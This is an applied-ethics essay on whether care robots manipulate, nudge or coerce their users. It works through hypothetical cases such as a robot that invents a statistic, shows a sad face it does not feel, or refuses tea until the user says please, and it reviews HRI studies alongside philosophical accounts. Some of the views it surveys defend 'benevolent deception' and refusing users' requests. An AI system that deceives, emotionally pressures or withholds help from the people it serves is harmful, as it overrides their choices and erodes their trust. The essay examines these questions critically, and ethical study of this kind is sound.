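The accounts disagree most about the open refusal. The robot hides nothing from Nina. She knows the rule, has true beliefs about what will happen, and can decide whether getting the tea is worth saying a word she does not want to say. Under the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, this is not manipulation. Under the pressure account, it very likely is, because the robot has stopped trying to convince her and is instead making her choice more burdensome.

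The refusal may still be unacceptable even if it isn't manipulation under the hidden-influence definition. Susser and colleagues say that coercion is no better than manipulation, and on their view an open influence that Nina cannot resist is coercive. A designer who worried only about hidden influence could justify almost any harsh rule by announcing it. Nina has already heard the announcement and it doesn't help her, but a way to get tea without saying the word would.

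Robotics researchers tend to mix these concerns. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 publications on robots in health care, education and homes. Its initial list of concerns describes manipulation as the possibility that a robot influences the user or lies. After consulting ethicists, the researchers built a web tool for designers, the HRI Value Compass. Its *Autonomy* entry describes manipulation as influence that is not fully transparent or not fully aligned with the user's own deliberation. Either condition is enough, so Nina's rule would count as manipulation even though it is transparent, because it plainly does not follow from her own deliberation about how to speak to a machine.

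On Klenk's account, whether the robot manipulates Nina depends on what its designers were trying to do. Suppose the robot explained that two cleaners had left because Nina shouted at them, and that the rule was meant to help her keep the next one. It would then be giving her a reason to be polite that exists whether or not the robot enforces the rule. If the robot just demands a "please", Nina has a reason to say the word, but only because of the rule.

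One response is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure and accept that the two forms are unrelated. Shlomo Cohen argues instead that no definition will work, and that influences are more or less manipulative according to features such as secrecy, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and unwanted effects on the target. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often better to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. This seems the most useful approach for robots, because different complaints need different remedies. Removing the false statistic would deal with the complaint against it, but Nina's complaint is about what she has to do or give up to get her tea.

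### A displayed feeling that the robot does not have

The sad face is a difficult case because Marie can understand it in several ways. She may take it as a signal, like the light on a kettle, that she has not drunk for some hours, which is true and relevant. She may think it shows how the robot feels and drink to cheer it up. Her reason is then false, since the robot has no feelings. Or she may play along, as people do with a puppet, without believing anything false.

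The robot's face may manipulate Marie even though drinking is good for her in all three cases. Massimo Renzo holds that getting someone to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason, can be manipulation. Marie's reason to drink is her own health. If she drinks because she feels guilty that the robot looks sad, the robot has replaced that reason with a worse one, and she may be no more likely to drink when it is switched off.

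Telling her that the robot has no feelings may not be enough to prevent this. In *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics*, Arnold and Scheutz describe how readily people attribute emotional qualities to robots, even when the robot fairly clearly cannot return any feeling. Soldiers have held funerals for bomb-detecting robots, and people have given presents to robot vacuum cleaners. So Marie might know that the face is a program and still feel a pang when it droops. The disclosure has probably solved the problem on the hidden-influence account, but it has not on the trickery account, because an emotion can be out of place even if every belief behind it is true.

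A robot's body may make the effect stronger. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites health care research in which people followed instructions from physical robots more than from tablets, and trusted the robots more. Other findings on trust are mixed. The paper also suggests that users may read a robot's personalised behaviour as intentional or caring, which could make them easier to influence. The ACCOMPANY mask appeared on a tablet, so it may have influenced users less than a face on the robot itself would have.

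Telling users that a robot is artificial does not work if they cannot understand this. Paro, a soft robot shaped like a baby seal, is used to comfort people with dementia, among others. According to the HRI Value Compass, critics have described it as emotionally persuasive to the point of manipulation, particularly where users cannot fully recognise that it is artificial. Paro mostly soothes people, but a robot that used their attachment to get them to comply would need a stronger justification.

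If a nurse looks sad because she is worried about Marie, Marie can correctly see from her face that another person cares whether she drinks. If the nurse puts the look on because it works with lonely patients, she is doing much the same as the robot. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that ideal persuasion should never appeal to an emotion that the persuader does not share. His rule would bar robots from every emotional display, including a cheerful good morning, which seems too strict. But it suggests an honest alternative to the sad face, which is for the robot to tell Marie that her nurse is concerned about how little she has been drinking, if that is true.

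Not everyone thinks a care robot must always be honest. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give an example of "benevolent deception" in which a physiotherapy robot obscures a stroke patient's true progress because this may help the patient recover. In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that robot deception is permissible under certain conditions, and sometimes even called for. His argument depends on how the deception affects the user's autonomy and her trust in what the robot communicates.

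These two considerations distinguish the cases fairly well. A patient who regains the use of her hand because the robot obscured her slow progress will have more control over her life afterwards, which counts in favour of the deception. But she might have stopped or changed her therapy if she had known the truth. A robot's expressive face may do little damage to trust if the pretence is obvious and the user can turn the face off.

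The invented statistic does badly on both. It gives Marie no more control over her treatment, and it makes her decide about her exercises based on something made up. If she finds out, she will also have grounds to doubt the robot when it reminds her to take her tablet. The same goes for the faked flat battery. Losing users' trust does more harm when they rely on the robot for medical reminders than when the robot is a toy.

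### Is manipulation always wrong?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Few define manipulation as wrongful influence, either. Allen Wood argues that moral argument goes better if words like "manipulation" describe facts about a situation, which can then give people reasons to condemn or approve of it.

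A more common view is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent (*pro tanto* wrong), but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Another is that there is only a presumption against manipulation (it is *prima facie* wrong), and that where the presumption fails, nothing is wrong with it. The difference matters for a designer who has good enough grounds for using the sad face. He should still prefer any honest method that would work about as well if manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but if the presumption has failed, the manipulation gives him no moral reason to look for one.

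The main argument that manipulation wrongs people starts from the idea that each person is entitled to make up her own mind. Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator takes over part of this process, so the decision is no longer fully hers, and that this harms her even when the manipulation is justified. Renzo's account is slightly different: the manipulator relies on the target's ability to respond to reasons and uses it for his own ends. This explains why a good outcome does not remove the complaint. Even if the invented statistic helps Marie's leg heal faster, she could still reasonably resent having been lied to.

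But manipulation sometimes seems to protect a person's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. A robot might do something similar for Emma, the alcoholic whose robot fetches her drinks. Suppose she has resolved to stop drinking but asks for whisky on a bad evening. The robot helps her keep her own resolution by telling her, falsely, that there is none left.

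Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could deny that these acts are wrong at all, but this is hard to accept, because it would surely have been better for the friend to help honestly. A more plausible reply is that the manipulation undermines the woman's autonomy that evening but protects it in the longer run, so it is wrong to some extent but justified overall. Renzo adds that even a kind manipulator imposes an end of his own, which is that the other person should reach her goal whether or not she now chooses to pursue it. Emma's robot could have reminded her of her resolution and her reasons for it. That might not have worked, but a designer who had never tried it would struggle to defend the lie.

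Sarah Buss rejects the link between manipulation and autonomy. She argues that a manipulator leaves the choice to his target and relies on her making one. She also thinks an autonomous person would not want to rule out all manipulation, since it is often harmless or even valuable, and courtship may depend on it. Her opponents can reply that false information makes a person less able to get what she has chosen to pursue. Marie is trying to balance the pain of walking against the speed of healing, and a made-up claim about other patients makes her worse at it.

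Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. But he defines manipulation broadly enough to include a good deal of ordinary tact, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well. Most manipulation in this sense is, unsurprisingly, innocent, so his disagreement with the others is at least partly about what the word means.

Sophie Gibert proposes that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that a manipulative act is wrong only if it infringes some other right. This explains why the invented statistic is wrong, if Marie has a right that the robot's makers not lie to her about her treatment. The sad face is harder to explain. If it plays on her loneliness every afternoon, Marie seems to have a complaint, but it is hard to name a right it infringes other than a right not to be manipulated.

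Marcia Baron combines the two common views. On her view, manipulation is presumed to be wrong, but the presumption can fail. Where it holds, manipulation is wrong, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong. The presumption fails for the emotional effects of a play or a feint in sport, because these are part of what people have come for. It would plausibly also fail for a user who chose the robot's expressive face herself, knowing what it was meant to do. It would hold for a user who learned months later that the designers had chosen a sad expression because guilt works on people who live alone, although the wrong might be small.

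Baron's view also fits the two remaining cases. The invented statistic is hard to justify because the robot could give a better reason that is true, that walking will help the ulcers heal. In Nina's case, calling the refusal manipulative because it pressures her would establish only a presumption against it. If the refusal is wrong, how seriously wrong it is depends on how badly she needs the tea and whether the robot was supposed to bring it anyway.

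## Nudges delivered by a robot

A designer who wants to avoid both lies and refusals can change how the robot presents the user's options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called this kind of influence a nudge. Their book *Nudge* (2008) defines it as any feature of the "choice architecture", the setting in which people choose, that predictably changes what they do without removing any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not, because it removes an option.

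Writers disagree about what else counts as a nudge. Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, quotes a later definition by Sunstein that covers reminders, warnings and GPS directions, provided that they "fully preserve freedom of choice". Marie's eight o'clock reminder is a nudge on this definition. Calboli, in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* (2022), excludes merely repeating information, because governments did that long before anyone talked about nudging. He includes influences that would not affect a perfectly rational chooser. The growing "Bring me water" option on the ACCOMPANY tablet is a nudge on either definition.

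The same act can be both a nudge and manipulation, because whether it is a nudge depends on what the person can still do, while most definitions of manipulation concern how the influence works on her. Marie can easily ignore the invented statistic about leg ulcers, so it may well be a nudge, but it is still a lie about her treatment.

### When only the robot can fetch it

When a canteen puts fruit in front of the cake, customers can still reach for the cake. It is harder to say that a robot's nudge leaves a user's options open if she depends on the robot to reach things for her and may have nobody else to do it.

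Calboli notes that a robot can nudge people indirectly by changing their surroundings, for instance by rearranging the pantry. Suppose a robot moves the biscuits to a high shelf and leaves the fruit on the counter. For someone steady on her feet, this is an ordinary nudge, but Marie would have to stretch on a painful leg to reach the biscuits. Emma cannot fetch food at all, so the effect on her depends on whether the robot will get the biscuits down when she asks. The new arrangement hardly affects her if it does so promptly, but if it refuses, she cannot have them.

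The ACCOMPANY tablet also hid some options, such as coffee with milk for someone who usually takes it black. Hiding an option could be a nudge for a user who can still make the drink herself or ask for it in some other way, but a ban for a user who can do neither.

Designers have to work out how hard it is for each user to avoid a nudge at the time she is choosing. Avoiding it may mean enduring pain, waiting, or repeating a request when a stroke has made speech difficult. A reasonable rule for dependent users would let the robot suggest one option, or offer it by default, as long as it brings the alternative just as quickly the first time the user asks.

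Nina's robot does not meet this standard. The test is how easily a person can decline to do what the nudge favours, so the rule does not pass just because saying "please" is easy. Nina wants her tea without saying "please", and the robot does not give her that option.

### Borenstein and Arkin: robots that encourage justice and charity

The nudges discussed so far are meant to benefit the user. In *Robotic Nudges* (2015), Borenstein and Arkin ask whether companion robots may also nudge their users into treating other people more justly. They use John Rawls's theory of justice as their example, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged. A robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when he refuses. An adult's robot might find free time in her calendar and suggest that she help with a literacy campaign.

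A second article, Borenstein and Arkin's *Nudging for Good* (2016), is about charity. A robot might suggest a heart charity to a user with a family history of heart disease, show "sad eyes" if she gives nothing, and look happy if she donates.

Part of the case for robots that nudge is that people are forgetful and distracted, and sometimes fail to do even what would plainly benefit them. A robot can also gesture, move closer or pat someone on the back, which a phone cannot. Borenstein and Arkin add that a user might be able to choose which kinds of influence her robot may use, control that nobody has over a human companion. She could also switch it off, so its influence may be easier to reverse than that of some biomedical methods for improving people's morals.

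One objection to these nudges, based on respect for persons, is that good motives may not justify intruding on a rational adult's choices. The techniques that raise money for charity can also sell products, and hackers might redirect them. Somebody also has to decide what counts as better behaviour, and ethical theories disagree about this. Klincewicz asks why a robot should promote charitable acts rather than something else. He also doubts that empathy, which the second article hopes to nurture, is a safe guide, because it can lead people to favour those they easily empathise with. He would prefer robots that use exercises from Stoic philosophy to prompt users to reflect on their choices and values. This avoids choosing a cause for the user, but someone must still decide what the robot asks.

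Borenstein and Arkin usefully separate the choices a designer faces, though they do not try to settle whether such robots would be acceptable. One choice is between positive nudges, such as praise, and negative ones, such as a show of disappointment. They warn that negative feedback may anger users and make them avoid the robot, in which case the feedback will not work. But a user who needs the robot to bring her meals cannot easily avoid it, so she may have to put up with the disappointment.

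Another choice is how much control to give the user:

- **Opt in.** The robot nudges her only in ways that she has deliberately selected.
- **Opt out.** The robot nudges her by default until she changes the setting.
- **No way out.** She cannot turn the nudges off, and can escape them only by not having the robot.

Opting in fits best with autonomy. The argument for opting out is that most people keep the setting they start with, so a good default will benefit more of them. But that default is itself a nudge to accept other nudges. Borenstein and Arkin also cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's worry that users may come to feel controlled by a technology that was supposed to give them control. They compare the "no way out" design to speed limiters in some cars, which are justified by the good of society.

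This last design exposes a gap in Thaler and Sunstein's test. Suppose a robot looks sad whenever its owner ignores a charity appeal, and she cannot turn this off. She can easily keep her money every time, as the test requires, but she cannot avoid the sad look. This matters more at home than in a canteen, because a companion robot may be with her all day.

Borenstein and Arkin cover this gap with ten questions for judging a nudge. Besides asking whether the person can avoid the nudge, they ask whether she is aware of it, whether she has any control over whether and how it occurs, and whether she is especially vulnerable to manipulation, as older or lonely people may be. Yet they also observe in the same article that a robot able to detect a "vulnerable moment" would be more likely to obtain a donation. That is probably true, and a good reason to keep such detection out of fundraising.

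Nudging someone for other people's benefit goes beyond paternalism, which is already controversial. In one of Borenstein and Arkin's examples, a robot taps a working parent because her child has been watching television alone for a long time. The parent might feel that the robot was calling her a bad parent. Because the tap was meant to benefit the child, she could not dismiss it just by saying that it did nothing for her.

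Even so, nudges for other people's sake are not always harder to justify. The child has a claim on her parent's attention, and Nina's cleaners have a claim not to be shouted at. A robot that reminds Nina not to shout at them is reminding her of a duty she already has. A particular heart charity has no comparable claim on a pensioner's savings, so the robot's sad eyes would mainly serve a cause someone else picked. Borenstein and Arkin themselves worry that users might give away money they need to pay their bills.

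### Rodogno: nudging how someone feels

All these nudges steer people towards a particular act. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno points out that social robots can also predictably change a user's thoughts and feelings. A good nurse can cheer up a whole ward, so Calboli seems to go too far in presenting this as a difference between robots and human nudgers. But a robot could influence users' thoughts and feelings every day, following a plan its makers had written.

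Some evidence suggests that robots have such effects. *The impact of encouraging utterances*, a six-week study of older adults' well-being, cites a meta-analysis in which social robots significantly reduced depression and loneliness among residents in long-term care. It also cites a four-week trial in Japan in which the robot BOCCO emo reduced loneliness in older people living alone.

These results are welcome, but the usual test for a nudge is hard to apply to them. If a robot makes Marie more cheerful, it hasn't steered her away from a particular option that she could still easily choose. Her mood may affect many later decisions. Suppose the manufacturer offers her a more expensive subscription on afternoons when the robot has just cheered her up. She can easily refuse each offer, but the company has already influenced how she will respond to it.

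A conference talk, *Who Is Afraid of Robotic Nudges?*, argues that liberalism gives no single answer about whether to permit nudging by robots, because that depends on how one understands autonomy and values it politically. Marie's improved mood illustrates this. On an endorsement account, it matters whether she is glad of the change on reflection. Christman would ask whether she would still accept it after learning how it came about. A republican would ask who controls the nudging and whether she can stop it. She might accept both the change and how it came about, but still have no say over what the company does next.

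### Do robots' nudges work?

Researchers have tried many ways of using a robot's body to persuade people. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change (2026)*, a systematic review, found that 13 of the studies it covered (34%) tried to make the robot seem more socially present. Some robots moved closer as they began to persuade, and one gestured towards a glass of water while suggesting a drink. Only three studies tried to persuade people by claiming that a behaviour is common.

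*Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst et al., 2025) compared two appeals by a robot in the same room as the participant. The 135 participants, aged about 25 on average, sat on a sofa and played a guessing game with Misty II, a 36 cm tall robot with a baby-like body and a childlike voice. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot throughout. After about ten minutes, the robot announced a five-minute break and urged participants to stand up and walk around. With half of them, it looked slightly concerned and said, "It would make me happy if you could stand up and walk around." With the others, it kept a neutral face and cited research on the health benefits of active breaks.

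Xu and colleagues filmed the break and measured how long each person was not sitting. Those who heard the appeal to the robot's happiness stayed active longer. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a modest difference of half a minute, or 0.4 standard deviations. Every group heard an appeal from the robot, so the study did not measure how much either appeal increased activity beyond what people do in any break.

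In the first round of the experiment, 66 participants were due to meet the robot again a week later. In an interim analysis, Xu and colleagues found that the participants' relationship with the robot had not strengthened significantly, and that the difference between the two appeals had not changed significantly between sessions. They therefore dropped the second session for later recruits. Participants who felt more attached to the robot did respond more to the health message, which suggests that attachment can make even plain advice more influential.

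An earlier study by Xu's group suggested the opposite. People who watched videos of a robot found appeals to the relationship less appropriate, reacted against them more strongly and formed weaker intentions to move. The earlier study measured intentions and the later one timed behaviour, but the contrast is still a reason for caution about judgements based on videos, such as those in the study of the ACCOMPANY mask, because people may disapprove of an appeal on a screen and still give in to it in person.

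The result is uncomfortable for designers because the more effective appeal was also the less honest one. Misty could not be happy, so on the trickery account of manipulation, getting someone to walk around to please it is suspect, whereas citing sound research is fine. The result does not show that older people would respond the same way at home, or for longer than five minutes.

In *Relational Appliances*, Bickmore, Arjmand and Terzioglu (2026) put a talking robotic head inside a refrigerator. Participants in a furnished test apartment watched comedy videos and fetched one snack during each of several breaks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a robot that recommended healthy snacks or one that only chatted. A hidden research assistant triggered everything the robot said. Most participants reported becoming more aware of their snack choices and said they would like such a robot at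 home. Many also found it persuasive. However, this was a pilot study, and participants' reports of being persuaded are weaker evidence of influence than a change in what they chose.

The refrigerator robot clearly meets the usual test for a nudge. People could take whatever they liked and shut the door, and the designers kept the messages short because people typically close a refrigerator within seconds. But some of the messages were dubious. The robot called itself a "certified nutrition robot", warned that the yogurt was about to run out, and claimed to have chilled the water specially for the participant. It also told people that the other volunteers had all chosen fruit. If any of these claims were untrue, they would be dishonest even though participants could easily ignore them.

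The evidence on charity is older and more remote from robots in the home. Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021), in *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*, showed 136 people in Japan an online video of two virtual robots tidying a meeting room. In all versions, one robot gave battery power to another that had run out. The participants then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to the robot with the low battery. They offered about 512 yen on average when the generous act came at the end of the video and 409 yen when it came at the beginning. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the answers (partial eta squared 0.032). Adding a scene of selfish behaviour made no significant difference (partial eta squared 0.002). Because the money was imaginary and no robot was present, the study only slightly supports the idea that a companion robot could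 make its owner more generous.

### The transparency argument

If some robotic nudges work, an obvious way to protect users is to tell them what the robot is doing. Calboli explains why many writers on nudging want this. Liberal democracies let governments influence people with bans and taxes, but he thinks it impermissible for a government to influence citizens in ways that they cannot detect or resist. Applied to robots, this suggests the following argument:

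1. A nudge respects a person's autonomy if she can detect it and resist it.
2. A robot can tell each user how it is trying to influence her, and why.
3. A user who knows this can detect the nudge and resist it.
4. Therefore, a robot can nudge its users while respecting their autonomy.

A robot could plausibly tell each user what it is doing. A supermarket cannot explain to every shopper how its shelves are arranged, but a robot that recognises Marie could explain the sad face in words she understands and answer her questions. She would also not have to watch for nudges herself. Some writers on nudging expect this of people, but it is a lot to ask of someone who is ill and lives with the robot all day.

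However, knowing about a nudge may not be enough to resist it. Calboli points out that men who see a fake fly in an airport urinal can tell what it is for and aim elsewhere, but people who are given a vaccination appointment by default cannot easily tell how far the default is affecting their decision, even though they may know that someone booked it to get them vaccinated. He thinks this makes the default virtually impossible to resist. That seems exaggerated, since anyone who objects to the vaccine can cancel, but a person can understand a default and still go along with it passively.

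The claim that an influence respects a user if she can detect and resist it also needs a qualification. If she lives with the influence, being able to resist it has to include being able to make it stop. Borenstein and Arkin ask whether it is acceptable to manipulate someone who knows that it is happening. Marie might understand the sad face and be able to ignore it at two, three and four o'clock, but drink at five to get some peace.

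Calboli sees a further problem in a robot's ability to adjust how much it discloses as well as how it nudges. It could explain a lot to one user and little to another. It could also collect data on how each user responds and find the mixture of nudging and disclosure that steers that user most effectively. He thinks the data might also help people reach their own goals, but warns that users who feel watched may rebel and start avoiding the robot.

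He leaves open whether designers should allow this, but it is a serious problem for the transparency argument. Suppose Marie's robot can explain its sad face in two ways. It can say, "I look sad because you haven't drunk since lunch." Or it can say that the designers chose the face because guilt makes people drink, and that she can turn it off. Both explanations are true, but suppose she drinks on eight afternoons out of ten after the first and on four after the second. Software set to get her to drink will settle on the first. The robot will then have told her something about the nudge every day, but the software will have selected the explanation that helps her less to resist it.

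A nudge that still works after it has been explained is not necessarily disrespectful. Marie may keep drinking because she agrees that she needs the water, or because she does not understand what the robot is doing. Someone could not tell which by counting her glasses, and would have to ask her what the face is for, why the designers chose it and how to turn it off.

The argument might hold if designers chose the explanation that users understand best, and kept it even if the nudge then worked less well. The robot could still adapt its wording to Marie's hearing, vocabulary or memory, because this would help her understand. But it should not adapt the explanation to how often she obeys.

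Some users might not want the robot to explain its nudges. Calboli imagines an obese person who believes that she will lose weight only if the robot hides its nudges from her, and who irrevocably asks it to do so. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's example of someone who sells himself into slavery. The robot would be following her instructions, but she would have given up the ability to find out what it was doing to her or to withdraw her request.

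## Withholding help: threat, refusal or therapy

A nudge still lets the user easily get what she asked for, but a refusal may not. Nina's robot will not bring her tea until she says please, Marie's might limit how often it fetches drinks so that she walks, and Emma's might refuse to bring alcohol at all. These refusals serve different purposes, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, coerce the user.

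### Threats, offers and baselines

Much of the modern debate about coercion starts from an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his conditions in its entry on coercion. One party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing something if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do it.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
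3. According to the claim, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Let P be whoever set the rule for Nina's robot, and let the action be asking sharply. The first four conditions clearly hold. The fifth depends on whether Nina gives in. If she holds out and goes without tea, then on Nozick's account P has tried to coerce her but failed. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most theorists agree with Nozick, while others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. The minority view seems more useful to a designer, who must set the rule before knowing whether Nina will give in.

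These conditions do not separate threats from ordinary bargains. A travel agent who refuses to hand over the holiday unless you pay also makes keeping your money less attractive. To separate the two, Nozick compared the proposal with a baseline. Roughly, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than the baseline if she does not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off than the baseline if she does. The two baselines he considered were the course of events that people would normally expect and the course of events that morality requires.

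Under the rule, Nina gets tea if she says please and no tea if she asks sharply. She would rather have the tea, so whichever baseline we use, we compare it with the outcome in which she goes without.

On the expected baseline, whether the rule is a threat or an offer depends on the robot's history, which the scenario does not give. Suppose that for six months the robot brought Nina tea however she asked, and then her daughter had the rule installed. Going without tea is now worse than what Nina was used to, so the rule is a threat. But if the robot has followed the rule since it arrived, Nina has never got tea by asking sharply, so refusing her leaves her no worse off than expected. The rule then counts as an offer of tea in return for courtesy.

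This is hard to accept, because it means a rule can stop being a threat just by lasting long enough. Nozick saw the problem. In his best-known example, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but plainly a threat compared with what ought to happen.

The expected baseline can also make an offer look like a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on ethics, explains Harry Frankfurt's objection that this baseline is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were before, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, which the handout calls the "subtraction baseline", is roughly what would have happened without the proposer's intervention. In Nina's case it is unclear what to subtract,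 because she would have her tea without the rule, but nobody would fetch it without the robot.

On the moral baseline, whether the robot is threatening Nina depends on what she is owed. If she pays for a robot that fetches things, or a care service has supplied it because she needs help with meals, she is entitled to the tea and "say please or no help" is a threat. If a rehabilitation service instead lent her the robot to help her live with other people again, on terms that included practising courtesy, she might have no claim to tea on demand, in which case a refusal would not make her worse off than she ought to be.

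Calling the robot a rehabilitation partner does not justify every refusal to help, however. A physiotherapist may decline to hand a patient her cup so that she reaches for it herself, but that does not entitle him to withhold it until she is polite. Nina is also owed some things whatever the robot's purpose, including enough to drink and a way to call for help after a fall.

Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, consider the heavier penalty of taking the robot away from a user who will not cooperate with it. She might then put up with prompts she dislikes to keep the services she values. They argue that this does not amount to coercion if the goals were reasonable and she understood them in advance. But if nothing replaces the robot and she cannot manage alone, she may end up worse off than she ought to be, however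 well she understood the terms.

Where the two baselines conflict, Nozick would use the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But people would also prefer free electricity, and a company that cuts off customers who don't pay is not usually coercing them. Nina's wish to have her tea no matter how she asks cannot alone make the rule a threat, because she also needs some claim to the tea.

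Alan Wertheimer holds that a threat is coercive only if it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. If a robot withholds a cup of tea until its user says please, the threat may fail the second condition even if it meets the first, because going without one cup is unpleasant but bearable. If the robot refuses to help her off the toilet until she says please, she has no reasonable choice. The rule "withhold help until the user is polite" could therefore be petty or coercive, depending on what help the user needs at the time.

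Wertheimer's view is "moralised", meaning that a legitimate proposal does not count as coercion. On other views, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, but justifiably. If Nina's rule turned out to be a legitimate part of her rehabilitation, then on a moralised view nobody would be coercing her, whereas on the other views somebody would be coercing her with a good enough reason. The second description seems better for judging robots because it includes the pressure on the user, which somebody then has to justify.

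Kiener adds that pressure can count as coercion for one purpose and not for another. A threat to break someone's window may be wrongful, but it would hardly excuse him for killing somebody to save the window. This matters when a robot withholds help to get a user's consent. Suppose Louis's relatives had his robot refuse to help him out of his chair until he agreed to let it report his falls. That pressure would not excuse Louis for committing a serious crime, but it would invalidate his consent to sharing the information.

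### Dependence and the lack of alternatives

How much pressure a refusal creates depends on what else the user can do. Joan McGregor assesses coercion by bargaining power rather than by a baseline. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when it takes advantage of her dependence on it, for instance because she has nobody else to turn to, and of its influence over whether she suffers a serious evil, such as the loss of her health or security.

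Nina may depend on the robot less than her fury suggests. She can use her arm again, so she can perhaps put the kettle on herself, in which case the robot has little power over her at teatime. Emma, however, cannot cook or fetch food, so if her robot withheld supper until she said please, both of McGregor's conditions would hold.

David Zimmerman holds that an offer can coerce when the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better. His example is an employer on an island who pays destitute people a pittance and also stops them from building boats to leave. A care agency would be in a similar position if it cancelled a user's home visits when the robot arrived and then had the robot set conditions on her meals.

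Nina's cleaners left because she was rude to them, so Zimmerman would presumably not hold their absence against the robot's owner. On McGregor's account their absence would still count, because the test is whether Nina has anyone else to turn to. McGregor seems to be right at least about the pressure, since someone who has driven her helpers away is as thirsty as someone whose agency has cut her visits.

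The robot may also have made its user more dependent. If it has fetched everything for a year, a supplier who then starts withholding help may be taking advantage of a weakness that the product helped to cause, even if the supplier did not intend this. That risk is a reason to reduce help gradually.

Joel Feinberg measured pressure by how frightening or unwelcome the threatened consequence is to the person who faces it. By this measure, the threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone who is terrified of being patted. That result is awkward, but less so for a robot that lives with a single user, because its designers can learn what she fears. A woman who has been alone all day may find two minutes of being ignored much harder to bear than the designers would.

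### Refusing to take part in harm

Trainers teach guide dogs "intelligent disobedience", which means disobeying a command that would lead the handler into danger. If a blind handler says "forward" at a kerb while a car is coming, the dog stays where it is until the car has passed.

A guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car serves the purpose behind its handler's command, because he wants to reach the other side alive and does not know about the car. Emma, however, knows what is in the glass, and her doctor has told her what it is doing to her. The guide dog would be a better model for a robot that refused to bring her a bottle because it contained cleaning fluid, or refused to bring a second dose of medicine because she had forgotten taking the first, than for one that refuses to bring her a drink.

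Another argument for refusing is that people do not have to help with something they believe is harmful. A home carer could decline to pour whisky for an alcoholic without claiming any right to stop her from drinking. The robot has no conscience to protect, but a clinic that owned it could reasonably decline to let its equipment be used this way. Emma would have a stronger complaint if she had bought the robot herself.

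A refusal of this kind is not a threat in Nozick's sense. The robot does not tell Emma that it will bring the drink if she behaves differently, and the owner is not using the drink to get her to do something else. An owner who only wants to avoid taking part in the harm has no reason to pour away the whisky or stop a neighbour from bringing some. If he also objects to the neighbour bringing it, his real aim is to keep Emma sober, and he has to defend that aim by appealing to her long-term good.

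The limit is of little use to Emma if there is no neighbour. J. R. Lucas described force as preventing someone, despite all his efforts, from doing what he could otherwise have done by himself. Emma could not have fetched the drink by herself, so the robot does not use force against her in this sense, but she goes without the drink just as she would if it had locked the cupboard.

Refusing may not prevent harm. People who are physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop suddenly, and some die. A robot that abruptly cut off Emma's only supply could put her in more danger that night than the drink would. Her doctor would have to plan any reduction, and somebody would have to monitor her.

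### Reducing help because effort is the treatment

Marie's case is different because fetching the drink herself will help heal her leg. Draper and Sorell compare the robot to a physiotherapist working on the principle of "no gain without pain", which can look callous to an observer. They think the principle is justified when the treatment does more good than harm, the harm is kept to a minimum and the patient agrees to both the goal and the method. They see no reason it should then matter whether a person or a machine applies it, provided the safeguards are the same.

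Engineers have designed rehabilitation robots that hold back help in small amounts. Many of these robots guide a patient's arm or leg through a movement after a stroke. If the robot does all the work, the patient gets little practice, but if it does none, she may not be able to move the limb at all. An "assist-as-needed" controller aims to give her just enough help to complete the movement.

Jeremy Emken, Raul Benitez and David Reinkensmeyer described a simple version for training people to walk in 2007. It can be written as:

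*next help = f × current help + g × current error*

The error is how far the limb strayed from its target on the last attempt. A larger error brings more help on the next attempt, and *g* sets how much more. The "forgetting factor" *f*, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the help fade when the patient is doing well.

For example, let *f* be 0.8 and *g* be 0.5, and suppose the robot is giving 10 units of help. If the patient makes no errors, the help falls to 8 units on the next attempt, then to 6.4 and then to about 5.1. If she now misses the target by 4 units, the help rises to about 6.1.

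Without forgetting, *f* would be 1, and the help would rise after every mistake and never come down. People's nervous systems also save effort when a movement is going well. The patient pushes a little less and the robot makes up the difference, until the robot is carrying the limb. Researchers call this "slacking", though patients need not be lazy or even aware of it. To prevent it, the robot has to reduce its help faster than the patient reduces her effort.

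Eric Wolbrecht and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2008 with Pneu-WREX, an air-powered exoskeleton for the arm. Stroke patients let the robot do much of the lifting until the researchers added a term to its controller that reduced its force. The patients then did more of the work themselves.

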